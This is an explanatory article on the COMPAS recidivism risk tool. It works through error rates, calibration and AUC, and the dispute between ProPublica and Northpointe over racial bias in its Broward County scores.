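# Predicting reoffending with COMPAS: error rates, fairness criteria and time-to-reoffence models

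## What COMPAS is and how a risk score is checked

COMPAS (Correctional Offender Management Profiling for Alternative Sanctions) is commercial software that courts and corrections agencies in the United States use to estimate how likely a defendant or offender is to commit a new crime. The company Northpointe created it in 1998. In January 2017, according to Wikipedia's *COMPAS (software)*, Northpointe merged with other justice technology firms to become equivant, which supplies the tool today. COMPAS became the standard example in arguments about racial fairness in prediction after *Machine Bias*, a 2016 investigation by the American news organisation ProPublica. The two sides of the dispute over that investigation counted errors in different ways, so this section first explains how errors are counted.

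### Purpose and users

Northpointe designed COMPAS for managing offenders, which includes predicting whether they will reoffend. The company's *Practitioners Guide to COMPAS* (2012) describes a web-based assessment of "risk and needs" that informs decisions about placement, supervision and case management. The risk scales estimate future offending. The needs scales describe problems that a probation officer or treatment programme might work on, such as substance abuse, unstable housing or a lack of job skills, and Northpointe does not use them directly to predict reoffending. The full assessment has forty-one scales, sixteen of which are needs scales for women. Northpointe compares risk scoring to car insurance, where insurers price a new driver's policy using the accident records of similar drivers. It also endorses using professional judgement alongside the score, so a person still makes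 the decision.

Agencies choose which scales to use. In Northpointe's example, a pretrial service might run only the scales for failure to appear in court before advising a judge on release. A probation department might then use the violence and recidivism scales to sort its caseload, and give the full assessment only to people who score moderate or high. equivant's *Practitioner's Guide to COMPAS Core* (2019) lists modules for pretrial, jail, probation, prison, parole and community corrections.

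Most of the public argument rests on records from Broward County, Florida. The sheriff's office there paid for Florida State University's *Broward County Jail Forecast, Risk Assessment Evaluation, and Cost-Benefit Analysis*, a 2009 and 2010 project that evaluated COMPAS as a screening tool for pretrial decisions. According to ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm*, the technical companion to its 2016 investigation, the county used the scores mainly to decide whom to release and whom to hold before trial. The county scored 18,610 people in 2013 and 2014, 11,757 of them at the pretrial stage. The scores may also have affected sentencing. *Algorithms in Judges’ Hands*, by Bahl, Topaz and colleagues, studies their effect on whether Broward judges ordered confinement as part of a sentence.

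The recidivism scale covers new offences over two years, whereas a pretrial judge has to consider the period up to the trial and whether the defendant will return to court.

### Where COMPAS is in use now

COMPAS is still on the market. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026) treat it as one of the prominent American tools and name equivant as its supplier in *Man and Machine*, a review of research on algorithms and judges. It is less clear how many agencies use it. On its undated page *Let’s Connect the Dots*, equivant claims more than 100 installations, including corrections departments in seven states, but that figure covers supervision and inmate classification systems as well as risk assessments. No public list of COMPAS users for 2025 or 2026 appears to exist. New York, Wisconsin and California have all used the tool at some point, but they may no longer do so.

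The evidence for Broward County is indirect but fairly strong. Each year the Florida legislature's research office, OPPAGA, surveys the county programmes that supervise defendants released before trial, including Broward's. For 2023 the programmes reported nine risk assessment tools between them. OPPAGA's *County Pretrial Release Programs* (2024) names all nine, and COMPAS is not one of them. A year later the programmes reported ten tools. OPPAGA's *County Pretrial Release Programs* (2025) names nine of those, again without COMPAS.

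So Broward's pretrial service had probably dropped COMPAS by 2023. This is an inference, as no public source appears to state it or give a date. It is also unclear whether another tool replaced COMPAS, since only 19 of the 32 programmes surveyed for 2023 used a risk tool. The survey was of pretrial programmes and doesn't cover probation or sentencing in the county.

### Scales, scores and categories

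Each pretrial defendant in the Broward data had at least three COMPAS scores, for the risk of recidivism, of violence and of failure to appear. The general recidivism scale covers any new misdemeanour or felony within two years of the assessment, the violent recidivism scale covers only violent offences, and the failure-to-appear scale covers missed court dates. A person can score high on one scale and low on another. A sample report that Northpointe prepared in 2006 has a bar for each of the three scales and a fourth for non-compliance in the community. In most writing on the subject, "the COMPAS score" means the general recidivism score.

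Every scale runs from 1 to 10. The score is a rank, so a 7 does not mean a 70% chance of reoffending. The software calculates a raw number from the person's record and answers, then compares it with those of a norm group, a reference sample of other offenders divided into ten roughly equal groups called deciles. A score of 4 places someone in the fourth decile from the bottom, with about 30% of the norm group in lower-risk deciles and about 60% in higher-risk ones.

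The *Practitioners Guide to COMPAS* gives the cut-points that convert raw scores to decile scores. In a mixed norm group of 7,381 people from prisons, jails, probation and parole, raw scores for general recidivism ran from −2.84 to 1.87. The fourth decile ended at −0.40 and the fifth at −0.20, so a raw score of −0.45 became a decile score of 4, and −0.35 became a 5.

Agencies could choose among eight norm groups, four for men and four for women, so identical answers could produce different scores in different places. Northpointe warns that if the norm group consists of very violent people, a low score for violence does not mean a low risk of violence.

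On these risk scales, COMPAS labels scores of 1 to 4 "low", 5 to 7 "medium" and 8 to 10 "high". Northpointe notes that supervision agencies are more interested in medium and high scores than in low ones, so ProPublica treated any score of 5 or more as a prediction of reoffending. From here on, "higher risk" means a score of 5 or more.

### The two-by-two table

Analysts check a risk score by comparing it with what happened afterwards. Ideally they would compare it with reoffence, meaning a new crime, but nearly all the data record rearrest instead, because nobody observes crimes the police never learn about. Analysts must also choose a follow-up horizon, the length of time after which they assess the outcome, which is usually two years.

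A court releases 100 hypothetical defendants, of whom COMPAS has labelled 50 higher risk and 50 low risk. Within two years, the police rearrest 40 of the 100.

| | Rearrested | Not rearrested | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Higher risk (5–10)** | 30 | 20 | 50 |
| **Low risk (1–4)** | 10 | 40 | 50 |
| **Total** | 40 | 60 | 100 |

The base rate is the share of the whole group who were rearrested, here 40 out of 100, or 40%. It depends on the group and how it is policed, and COMPAS does not affect it.

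Two of the cells contain mistakes. The 20 people with a higher-risk label who were not rearrested are false positives, and the 10 with a low-risk label who were rearrested are false negatives. Turning these counts into rates requires choosing what to divide them by, and many of the later problems start with that choice.

The false positive rate is the share of people who were not rearrested who had the higher-risk label, which is 20 out of 60, or 33%. The false negative rate is the share of people who were rearrested who had the low-risk label, which is 10 out of 40, or 25%. Each rate is calculated down one column of the table, so it covers only people with the same outcome.

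Positive predictive value, which is calculated along a row, is the share of people with the higher-risk label whom the police went on to rearrest. In the invented group, that is 30 out of 50, or 60%. The other 20 people in that row are the same 20 counted in the false positive rate. They are a third of the people who were not rearrested and two fifths of the people with the higher-risk label, and both fractions are equally correct.

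A defendant who will not reoffend has reason to care about the false positive rate, which is the chance that such a person is labelled high risk anyway. A judge at the hearing has only the label and cannot know whether the defendant will reoffend, so the more useful number for the judge is the predictive value, the chance that the label is correct.

Accuracy, the share of all predictions that came true, is 70% here. It can be high even when a model misses every reoffender. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi point out that if fewer than 5% of a group reoffend, a model that never predicts reoffending is right more than 95% of the time. Labelling all 100 invented defendants low risk would give 60% accuracy, a false positive rate of zero and a false negative rate of 100%.

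All of these figures also depend on the cutoff between the labels. Suppose the 50 higher-risk people divide into medium and high as follows.

| Category | People | Rearrested | Not rearrested |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Low (1–4)** | 50 | 10 | 40 |
| **Medium (5–7)** | 30 | 15 | 15 |
| **High (8–10)** | 20 | 15 | 5 |

If the court now flags only scores of 8 and above, 5 of the 60 people without a rearrest are still flagged, and the false positive rate drops from 33% to 8%. Positive predictive value rises to 75% (15 of 20). However, 25 of the 40 people with a rearrest are now classed as lower risk, a false negative rate of 63%. These rates changed because the threshold moved, while everyone's score stayed the same. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi call the choice of threshold normative rather than empirical. The example supports this, because data can show how many errors of each kind a threshold produces,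 but somebody has to decide how many wrongly flagged people are acceptable to avoid missing one offender.

### Calibration and ranking

Two further checks use the scores themselves and need no single dividing line.

Strict calibration applies to tools that give a probability: among people given a 10% risk of rearrest, about 10% should be rearrested. A COMPAS decile is only a rank, so the analyst must either assign an expected rearrest rate to each score and compare it with the actual rate, or use a looser test called calibration within groups, which checks whether people with the same score are rearrested at the same rate in every group.

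New York's criminal justice agency, DCJS, checked the COMPAS recidivism scale on probation cases and found that the rate of any rearrest rose steadily, from 9.1% among people who scored 1 to 64.1% among those who scored 10. By category, the rates were 16.9% for low, 32.7% for medium and 53.8% for high. Expected and actual rates were close at every score. Even so, nearly half of the probationers in the high category were not rearrested.

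A risk score can be calibrated for a population as a whole but not for groups within it. In Broward, ProPublica estimated that 61.2% of the men whom COMPAS rated high risk reoffended within two years, against 47.5% of the women with the same rating. Norming may explain some of that gap. Under the default setting in Northpointe's 2012 guide, the software ranked women against other women and men against other men, so the same score could correspond to different risks for a woman and a man. Whatever the cause, a judge who treated the two ratings as equal would have overestimated the women's risk. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi note that very few validation studies report any measure of calibration.

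Ranking accuracy measures only how well a score orders people. It is the share of pairs, each made up of one person who was rearrested and one who was not, in which the rearrested person had the higher score, with ties counted as half. The invented group has 40 people who were rearrested and 60 who were not, which gives 2,400 pairs. Using the three categories as the score, the rearrested person scores higher in 1,425 pairs and lower in 275, and the other 700 are ties. The ranking accuracy is therefore (1,425 + 350) ÷ 2,400, or about 0.74.

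This number is the area under the curve, or AUC. The curve plots the share of rearrested people that a tool flags against its false positive rate, as the threshold moves from strictest to loosest. Random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect ordering gives 1.

A tool can have a good AUC and poor calibration, or the reverse. If it gives all 100 invented defendants a stated risk of 40%, its calibration is perfect because 40 of them are rearrested, but its AUC is 0.5 because everyone has the same score. Halving every risk stated by a calibrated tool would make the probabilities wrong but leave the AUC unchanged, because the defendants would stay in the same order.

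Northpointe's guide collects seven studies of COMPAS, most of them by the company's own researchers, with AUCs between 0.65 and 0.74 depending on the place and the outcome. The AUC in the New York probation check was 0.71. A systematic review cited by Dyevre and Shahvaroughi found AUCs of 0.64 to 0.73 across six pretrial tools, including COMPAS, so COMPAS is about typical of its kind.

The verbal labels given to AUC values are less reliable than the values themselves. Northpointe's guide calls an AUC of 0.65 to 0.69 "modest to moderate", while an earlier Northpointe study, quoted by ProPublica, calls 0.60 to 0.70 "low to moderate". If we ignore ties, an AUC of 0.70 means that in three out of ten pairs of one person who reoffended and one who did not, the tool gives the higher score to the person who did not.

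## How ProPublica measured errors by race

ProPublica described two earlier studies that tested whether COMPAS predicted equally well for each race, but not whether wrong labels fell on one race more than another. In 2009, Northpointe co-founder Tim Brennan and two colleagues reported a ranking accuracy of 67% for Black men and 69% for white men. A year later, researchers at Florida State University called the tool's accuracy in Broward "equivalent" across races.

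ProPublica took its method for comparing errors by race from a small 2006 study of a different tool, the Level of Service Inventory-Revised. Kevin Whiteacre of the Salvation Army studied 532 men in a work-release programme and sorted them into a two-by-two table by risk label and outcome. The tool had wrongly classified 42.7% of the African American men as high risk, compared with 27.7% of the white men.

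### Building the data file

ProPublica chose Broward because it is a large county that used COMPAS before trial, and because Florida has strong open-records laws. The reporters filed a public records request with the sheriff's office, received the scores of all 18,610 people assessed in 2013 and 2014, and kept only the 11,757 pretrial cases.

To find out whether these people reoffended, the reporters downloaded about 80,000 criminal records, up to 1 April 2016, from the county court clerk's website. They added jail records from the sheriff and prison records from the state. They linked a score to a criminal record when the first name, last name and date of birth matched, as Florida State University had done. Mistakes in some of these entries produced false matches. In a random sample of 400 cases, ProPublica found 15 errors, a rate of 3.75% (plus or minus 1.8 percentage points). It did not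 break the errors down by race, but there are too few to explain gaps as wide as those it later found.

ProPublica defined reoffending as a new arrest within two years. It counted an offence if it led to a jail booking and took place after the crime that had prompted the COMPAS assessment. It left out traffic tickets, some breaches of municipal ordinances, arrests for missing a court date, and later charges for older crimes. It still counted minor offences such as driving with an expired licence. ProPublica used the sheriff's race categories, which list Hispanic defendants separately from Black and white defendants.

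The error tables cover 7,214 people, of whom 3,696 were Black and 2,454 white. The selection rule, given in code in Berkeley D-Lab's *Chapter 4 Bias in the algorithm*, a teaching notebook that reruns the analysis, keeps anyone rearrested within 730 days and anyone else followed for more than 730 days. *ProPublica’s COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019) showed that ProPublica applied this rule unevenly and so overstated the two-year rearrest rate (45.1% instead of 36.2%). The mistake barely changes the false positive and false negative rates.

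ProPublica released its data and code in a public repository, *Data and analysis for 'Machine Bias'*, so anyone can repeat the calculations.

### The error tables

With scores of 5 or more counted as higher risk, the figures for the two groups were as follows.

| | Rearrested | Not rearrested | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Black defendants, higher risk** | 1,369 | 805 | 2,174 |
| **Black defendants, low risk** | 532 | 990 | 1,522 |
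| **White defendants, higher risk** | 505 | 349 | 854 |
| **White defendants, low risk** | 461 | 1,139 | 1,600 |

These counts give the following rates.

| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| **False positive rate** | 805 ÷ 1,795 = 44.85% | 349 ÷ 1,488 = 23.45% |
| **False negative rate** | 532 ÷ 1,901 = 27.99% | 461 ÷ 966 = 47.72% |
| **Positive predictive value** | 1,369 ÷ 2,174 = 62.97% | 505 ÷ 854 = 59.13% |
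| **Base rate** | 1,901 ÷ 3,696 = 51.43% | 966 ÷ 2,454 = 39.36% |

Among people with no rearrest, 44.9% of Black defendants had a higher-risk label, nearly twice the rate for white defendants (23.5%). Among people with a rearrest, 47.7% of white defendants had a low-risk label, compared with 28.0% of Black defendants. ProPublica's summary describes this second gap as "almost twice as often", which somewhat overstates the ratio of 1.7.

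The predictive values are much closer for the two groups. Among defendants labelled higher risk, the label proved wrong for 37% of Black defendants and 41% of white defendants. ProPublica published these figures too, and acknowledged that COMPAS made mistakes with both groups at roughly the same rate. Northpointe and the criminologist Anthony Flores later based their objections on similar comparisons.

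Also, 59% of Black defendants had the label, compared with 35% of white defendants. The police rearrested about half of the Black defendants and two fifths of the white defendants. ProPublica's tables do not include these base rates, but *Predicting Crime*, a chapter of the textbook Elements of Data Science, reproduces the tables from the public file and calculates the rates from the same counts.

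Of the 7,214 people in the file, COMPAS labelled 3,317 as higher risk, and 2,035 of those (61%) were rearrested. ProPublica's news story used this figure to call COMPAS "somewhat more accurate than a coin flip". That comparison is misleading because 61% is a predictive value, the share of higher-risk labels that were correct. Labels assigned at random would be correct about 45% of the time, the rearrest rate for the whole file, rather than 50%. COMPAS's overall accuracy, counting both higher-risk and lower-risk labels, was 65%.

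The racial gap is similar in the smaller sample of 6,172 people that ProPublica used for its regression, described below. For that sample, Responsibly's *Demo*, part of the documentation for a fairness-testing software package, computes false positive rates of 42.3% for Black defendants and 22.0% for white defendants. The false negative rates are 28.5% for Black defendants and 49.6% for white defendants.

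### Counting only scores of 8 to 10

Elements of Data Science calls ProPublica's cutoff arbitrary. A judge might not read a "medium" score, 5 to 7, as a prediction that someone will reoffend, so ProPublica ran the test again, counting only scores of 8 to 10 as higher risk. The false positive rate fell to 16% for Black defendants and 5% for white defendants.

With a stricter cutoff, the disparity grew as a ratio, from about 2:1 to about 3:1, but shrank as a difference, from 21 percentage points to 11. The stricter cutoff would have wrongly labelled fewer people of either race as higher risk, but a larger share of those mislabelled would have been Black.

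Black and white defendants have very different score distributions. In the sample of 6,172, Responsibly counts 605 white defendants with a score of 1, and the number falls almost steadily to 50 at a score of 10. Black defendants' scores are spread fairly evenly, with 365 defendants at a score of 1 and 227 at a score of 10. About 27% of Black defendants scored 8 or more, compared with 11% of white defendants.

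ProPublica did not give false negative rates for the stricter cutoff, but they cannot have been lower than before for either group.

### The regression on race

The error tables do not adjust for differences in age or criminal record. ProPublica tried to do so with a logistic regression, a model that estimates how several characteristics together change the odds of an outcome. It modelled the COMPAS label (low or higher risk) using race, age band, sex, number of prior offences, whether the current charge was a misdemeanour or a felony, and whether the person was rearrested within two years.

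If p is the probability of a higher-risk label, the fitted model for Black and white defendants is:

ln(p ÷ (1 − p)) = −1.526 + 0.477 (if Black) + 1.308 (if under 25) − 1.356 (if over 45) + 0.269 × priors + 0.221 (if female) − 0.311 (if charged with a misdemeanour) + 0.686 (if rearrested)

The left side is the logarithm of the odds, which are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it does not. Other racial groups have their own terms. The term for Hispanic defendants is −0.428, so they were less likely than comparable white defendants to get a higher-risk label.

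ProPublica based its claim that Black defendants were "45 percent more likely" to receive a higher score on the coefficient for Black defendants, 0.477. Since e^0.477 is 1.61, being Black multiplies the odds of a higher score by 1.61. Odds differ from probabilities, so this does not mean "61% more likely", and converting the odds ratio to a ratio of probabilities requires a starting probability.

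ProPublica starts with the person for whom every term except the constant is zero, a white man aged 25 to 45 with no priors who faces a felony charge and was not rearrested. His log odds are −1.526, which gives odds of 0.217 and a probability of 0.217 ÷ 1.217, or 17.9%. For a Black man who is otherwise the same, the odds are 0.217 × 1.61, or 0.350, and the probability is 25.9%, which is 1.45 times as high.

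Berkeley D-Lab's *Chapter 2 Bias in the Data (Risk of Recidivism Analysis)* sets out the conversion as a formula, in which OR is the odds ratio and p₀ the starting probability:

ratio of probabilities = OR ÷ (1 − p₀ + p₀ × OR)

The "45 percent" figure therefore applies to one kind of defendant, and the model gives different figures for others, as these examples for men facing a felony charge show.

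| | White man | Black man | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Over 45, no priors, not rearrested** | 5% | 8% | 1.56 |
| **25 to 45, no priors, not rearrested** | 18% | 26% | 1.45 |
| **Under 25, no priors, not rearrested** | 45% | 56% | 1.27 |
| **25 to 45, five priors, rearrested** | 62% | 73% | 1.17 |

The odds ratio is 1.61 in every row. The ratio of probabilities shrinks as the starting probability rises, because a man who already has a 62% chance of the label would need a chance of almost 100% to be 61% more likely to get it. In percentage points, the difference is largest in the third row. "45 percent more likely" fairly describes the second row, but it is too simple as a general statement about Black defendants.

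Age predicted a higher-risk label more strongly than race did. By the same conversion, defendants under 25 were 2.5 times as likely to get that label as those aged 25 to 45. Women were 19% more likely to get it than comparable men, although the police rearrested women less often.

ProPublica adjusted for later rearrest, even though it happened after COMPAS scored the defendants, to address the objection that Black defendants scored higher because more of them went on to reoffend. The race coefficient remains after that adjustment, so the difference in recorded rearrests does not fully account for the difference in scores.

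*Machine Bias* describes the regression as having "isolated the effect of race", but the model can't do that because it omits information that COMPAS collects. COMPAS draws on 137 questions, some answered by the defendant and some from criminal records. None asks about race, but they do cover whether a parent had been in jail, how many friends took illegal drugs and how often the person got into fights at school. ProPublica's model contains none of these answers, so if they differ on average between Black and white defendants, the race coefficient will absorb the difference. Critics have also objected that the model misrepresents the role of age.

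Brennan gave ProPublica a plausible explanation of how race could affect the score even though it is not one of the questions. He said it is difficult to build a score without items that correlate with race, such as poverty and joblessness, and that leaving them out makes the score less accurate. Such items could raise Black defendants' scores on average. Whether to call that bias is a separate question from whether the coefficient is real.

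Researchers still disagree about the cause. *The Overstated Cost of AI Fairness in Criminal Justice* (Cofone and Khern-am-nuai, 2026) applies causal inference methods to ProPublica's data and concludes that race causes higher risk scores and is not merely correlated with them. It also attributes part of the bias to the data and part to the model. However, it describes ProPublica's file as the dataset that trained COMPAS, when the file contains scores produced by the finished tool. The division between data and model therefore applies to models that researchers train on this file, and probably does not apply to COMPAS.

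### The violence score

ProPublica repeated the analysis for the separate violent recidivism score. ProPublica used the FBI's definition of violent crime, which covers murder, manslaughter, forcible rape, robbery and aggravated assault. The tables cover 6,454 people, of whom 736 were rearrested for a violent crime within two years.

| | Black defendants | White defendants | All defendants |
|---|---|---|---|
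| **False positive rate** | 38.1% | 18.5% | 27.9% |
| **False negative rate** | 38.4% | 62.6% | 47.1% |
| **Positive predictive value** | 20.7% | 16.8% | 19.6% |
| **Base rate** | 13.9% | 9.1% | 11.4% |

The racial pattern is the same for violent rearrest. Among defendants with no violent rearrest, Black defendants were twice as likely as white defendants to have had a higher-risk label. Among those with a violent rearrest, white defendants were 63% more likely than Black defendants to have had a low-risk label. The white false negative rate is based on fairly few people, since only 206 white defendants had a violent rearrest, 129 of whom had a low-risk label.

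The matching regression used 4,020 people and produced a race coefficient of 0.659. The starting probability was lower, at 9.6%, and rose to 17.0% for an otherwise identical Black defendant, which is the source of ProPublica's "77 percent more likely". Being under 25 had a far larger effect. ProPublica reported it as 6.4 times "more likely", which by the same conversion means 7.4 times as likely.

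The most quoted result was the predictive value. Of the 1,986 people labelled higher risk for violence, 389 (20%) were rearrested for a violent offence. ProPublica's news story described all 1,986 as "people predicted to commit violent crimes", though many had only a medium score.

The drop from 61% for any rearrest to 20% for a violent one looks like a collapse in the tool's performance. It is almost entirely an effect of rarity. Pollanen (2026), in *The Likelihood Ratio Wall*, separates the two by using the likelihood ratio, which is the share of rearrested people who had the label divided by the share of people not rearrested who had it. In odds form, the rule is:

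odds that the label is right = odds of rearrest in the whole group × likelihood ratio

ProPublica's tables give likelihood ratios of 1.94 for general recidivism and 1.89 for violent recidivism, so the two labels are about equally informative. For any rearrest, the odds in the whole group are 3,251 to 3,963, or 0.82. Multiplying by 1.94 gives odds of 1.59, or a probability of 61%. For a violent rearrest, the odds in the whole group are 736 to 5,718, or 0.13. Multiplying by 1.89 gives odds of 0.24, or a probability of 20%.

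At this base rate, the violence label would need a likelihood ratio of about 7.8 to be right even half the time. Pollanen puts the ratio for current tools at about 2 to 6. At a base rate of 3%, which is more typical of violent felony arrests before trial, the label would need a ratio of 32.

The cutoff also affects the predictive value for violence. Pollanen counts only the "high" label and finds a predictive value of 47% in Broward. This does not contradict ProPublica's 20%, because the stricter label and a higher base rate both raise Pollanen's figure. Pollanen used a different selection of 4,743 people, 17.3% of whom had a violent rearrest.

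### The news story and the courtroom

*Machine Bias* opens with two arrests for petty theft. Brisha Borden, who is Black, was 18 when she and a friend took a child's bicycle and a scooter, worth a total of $80. She had four juvenile misdemeanours on her record and scored 8. Vernon Prater, who is white, was 41 and had shoplifted tools worth $86.35. He had already served five years in prison for armed robbery and attempted armed robbery, and he scored 3. Two years later Borden had no new charges, while Prater was serving eight years for stealing electronics from a warehouse.

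The two cases illustrate the errors, but the evidence for a disparity is in the tables, because two cases cannot show how common a pattern is. The same file contains 349 white defendants who were labeled higher risk and not rearrested, and 532 Black defendants who were labeled low risk and rearrested, so a reporter could have found a pair with the races reversed.

The tables also don't show what judges did with the scores. Broward's sheriff adopted COMPAS in 2008 as an alternative to building another jail, and judges received the scores at release hearings. ProPublica found that people with higher scores spent slightly longer in jail before trial. Responsibly reports a correlation of 0.21, so the score accounts for only about 4% of the variation in length of stay. Even this correlation may not come from judges using the scores. ProPublica points out that people with high scores may be poorer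 and less able to pay bond.

John Hurley, the judge who oversaw most of the county's pretrial release hearings, told ProPublica that he had not relied on COMPAS "in a couple years". He looked instead at the charge, the person's record, their ties to the community and any missed court dates. If that is accurate, many of the 805 Black and 349 white defendants wrongly labelled higher risk may not have been harmed by the label. Hurley raised the bond for Borden and her friend from the recommended $0 to $1,000 each, and both spent two nights in jail. He could not recall whether the scores had influenced him.

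ProPublica's clearest evidence that a score changed a decision comes from a sentencing case in Wisconsin. Paul Zilly had stolen a lawnmower and some tools. The prosecutor recommended a year in county jail, and the two sides agreed on a plea deal. Judge James Babler saw that COMPAS rated Zilly a high risk for violence, rejected the deal and imposed two years in state prison. On appeal, Brennan testified that he had not designed COMPAS for sentencing, and Babler cut the term to 18 months. Babler said he would probably have given 18 months in the first place without COMPAS.

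## How Northpointe defended the scores

Northpointe replied on 8 July 2016 with *COMPAS Risk Scales: Demonstrating Accuracy Equity and Predictive Parity*, a 37-page report by William Dieterich, Christina Mendoza and the company's co-founder Tim Brennan. They reanalysed ProPublica's data and rejected its finding of racial bias. Northpointe's main complaint, summarised on its website in *Response to ProPublica*, was that ProPublica used statistics that take no account of base rates, which were higher for Black defendants. The two sides argued about which people to compare and hardly disputed each other's counts.

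### Accuracy equity and predictive parity

Dieterich and colleagues use "accuracy equity" to mean that the scale has the same AUC for each race, so it ranks defendants by risk equally well within each group. For general recidivism, they found an AUC of 0.69 for both Black and white defendants. ProPublica's measure of ranking accuracy, which takes time into account, was also nearly equal, at 62.3% for Black defendants and 62.5% for white defendants.

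"Predictive parity" means that a label is equally likely to be right for every group. For the higher-risk label, that likelihood is the positive predictive value, the share of people labelled higher risk who were rearrested. For the low-risk label, it is the negative predictive value, the share of people labelled low risk who were not rearrested.

| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
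| **Higher-risk label correct** | 63% | 59% |
| **Higher-risk label wrong** | 37% | 41% |
| **Low-risk label correct** | 65% | 71% |
| **Low-risk label wrong** | 35% | 29% |

The same figures appear in ProPublica's own tables. Among defendants with the same label, Black defendants were rearrested more often than white defendants, by four percentage points for higher risk and six for low risk. These gaps are Northpointe's best evidence, because they would be reversed if the labels had exaggerated the risk of Black defendants.

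Northpointe called the difference between 63% and 59% slight but did not test it. In *Debating Algorithmic Fairness*, a study of the exchange, Hamilton (2019) tested the gaps for both the higher-risk and low-risk labels on a sample of 5,278 people. Both were statistically significant, meaning larger than chance would readily produce. By the same test on ProPublica's file of 7,214 people, the higher-risk gap is right at the usual 5% threshold and the low-risk gap is clearly significant. Strictly speaking, then, Northpointe did not show parity. Hamilton also treats the low-risk gap as a disparate impact on Black defendants, which is harder to accept because a low-risk label that is wrong more often for them is, if anything, lenient towards them.

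Comparing defendants by risk label is a coarse test because each label covers several scores. Corbett-Davies, Pierson and colleagues (2016), in *A computer program used for bail and sentencing decisions was labeled biased*, compared reoffending rates by race at each score for about 5,000 of the Broward defendants. The overall rate rose from 22% at the lowest score to 81% at the highest. Among people who scored 7, it was 60% for white defendants and 61% for Black defendants, and the two groups' rates were roughly equal at the other scores too. This property, called calibration within groups, supports Northpointe more strongly than the two predictive values do.

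### What a judge can know

Dieterich and colleagues called false positive and false negative rates "Model Errors", and the shares of wrong labels in the table above "Target Population Errors". They wrote that Model Errors are "of no practical use to a practitioner in a criminal justice ...".

Northpointe's reason is that a judge sees the label but not the outcome, so only a predictive value applies directly to the defendant. This is a good argument for a single hearing but a weak one when a county is deciding whether to use the tool. Like error rates, predictive values and the AUC are calculated from people whose outcomes are already known. A county reviewing two years of records can see who did not reoffend and count how many of them it had labelled higher risk. ProPublica made a similar point in its general reply that July, contrasting the needs of judges with those of defendants. It quoted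 the statistician Andrew Gelman, who said a system could look unbiased to the person passing sentence and biased to the defendant.

Hamilton found that Northpointe was inconsistent about these rates. The AUC, which the company promoted, is calculated entirely from true and false positive rates. In a 2017 guide, the company also cited similar error rates across groups in a California county as evidence of "model error fairness". Hamilton found neither of the two capitalised terms in the company's earlier public documents on COMPAS.

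### Joining medium and high scores

Northpointe also objected that ProPublica had inflated the false positive rate by counting medium scores as higher risk. The criminologists Flores, Bechtel and Lowenkamp took up the point that September in *False Positives, False Negatives, and False Analyses*. They argue that COMPAS estimates probabilities in three categories and was never meant to give a yes or no answer. In their view, analysts who need two groups should count medium scores with high scores, then with low scores, and report both results, as they did for 3,175 Black and 2,103 white defendants.

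| | Black, 5–10 flagged | White, 5–10 flagged | Black, 8–10 flagged | White, 8–10 flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **False positive rate** | 42% | 22% | 14% | 5% |
| **False negative rate** | 28% | 50% | 62% | 80% |
| **Positive predictive value** | 65% | 59% | 75% | 73% |

The cutoff affects how many people a court would wrongly flag, but it does not account for the racial pattern, which appears at both cutoffs. ProPublica replied that the disparity in false positives was larger at the stricter cutoff, which is true only of the ratio. It also cited Northpointe's own guide to defend combining the two categories.

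The table also shows how accuracy equity can coexist with unequal errors. Subtracting each false negative rate from 100% gives the share of rearrested people whom the tool flagged. Plotting that share against the false positive rate gives four points on the AUC's curve. At the strict cutoff, the false positive rate and the share flagged are 5% and 20% for white defendants, and 14% and 38% for Black defendants. At the loose cutoff, they are 22% and 50% for white defendants, and 42% and 72% for Black defendants. All four points lie close to a single smooth curve. COMPAS ranks defendants within each group about equally well, but a cutoff of 5 falls much further along the curve for Black defendants because their scores are higher on average. Equal areas under the curve therefore do not show whether error rates are equal at the cutoff a court uses.

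ProPublica's narrower complaint was that Northpointe had smoothed its curves, although COMPAS scores are whole numbers, and that the smoothing hid differences between the races. This is a fair criticism of the curves, but the claim of unequal accuracy still fails. Flores and colleagues used the ten scores themselves and found AUCs of 0.70 for Black defendants and 0.69 for white defendants.

### A regression test for predictive bias

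Flores and colleagues' main contribution is a test that psychologists use on educational and employment exams. An exam is biased in this sense if the same mark predicts different results for different groups. Applied to COMPAS, the test fits an equation for the odds of rearrest:

ln(odds of rearrest) = a + b × score + c (if Black) + d × score (if Black) + terms for age and sex

The last race term, d, is the coefficient on the product of race and score. The test can detect two kinds of difference between the groups. If d is not zero, the slopes differ, and an extra point on the scale adds more risk in one group than in the other. If d is zero but c is not, the lines are parallel with different intercepts, and one group has higher odds of rearrest at every score.

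Flores and colleagues fitted four versions of the model to data on the 5,278 defendants. All four include age and sex. The first adds race, the second adds the score instead, the third adds both, and the fourth adds both and their product. The numbers below are odds ratios, so 1 means no effect. An asterisk marks results they reported as statistically significant.

| | Age, sex and race | Age, sex and score | Age, sex, score and race | All, with product |
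|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Black** | 1.45* | – | 1.09 | 1.12 |
| **Each point of score** | – | 1.30* | 1.30* | 1.30* |
| **Score × Black** | – | – | – | 0.99 |

Without the COMPAS score in the model, Black defendants have 45% higher odds of rearrest than white defendants of the same age and sex. Adding the score shrinks the difference to 9%, which is no longer statistically significant. The product term for race and score is 0.99, so each extra point raises the odds by almost the same proportion in both groups. Flores and colleagues concluded that a given score means roughly the same likelihood of rearrest whatever the defendant's race, and said they had found no evidence of racial bias.

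Hamilton ran the test on the same people without controlling for age and sex. The slopes again matched, but the odds ratio for race was 1.14 and significant at the 5% level. Hamilton's version is closer to the position of a judge who goes by the score alone, while that of Flores and colleagues compares people of the same age and sex. The two results differ little in practice. Hamilton's coefficients imply that, at a score of 5, about 48% of white defendants and 51% of Black defendants are rearrested. By the exam standard, this is bias in favour of Black defendants, because the score slightly understates their risk relative to that of white defendants.

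The result for violent rearrest is less clear than Flores and colleagues suggest. Among people rated high risk for violence, 47% of Black defendants and 38% of white defendants had a violent rearrest. In the regression on 3,967 people, the odds ratio for race was 1.24 after adjustment for the score. Flores and colleagues call this insignificant, but comparing their fit statistics for the models with and without race gives a p-value of about 0.02. "No evidence of bias" is too confident for a difference of that size, although here too the score would be understating the risk of Black defendants.

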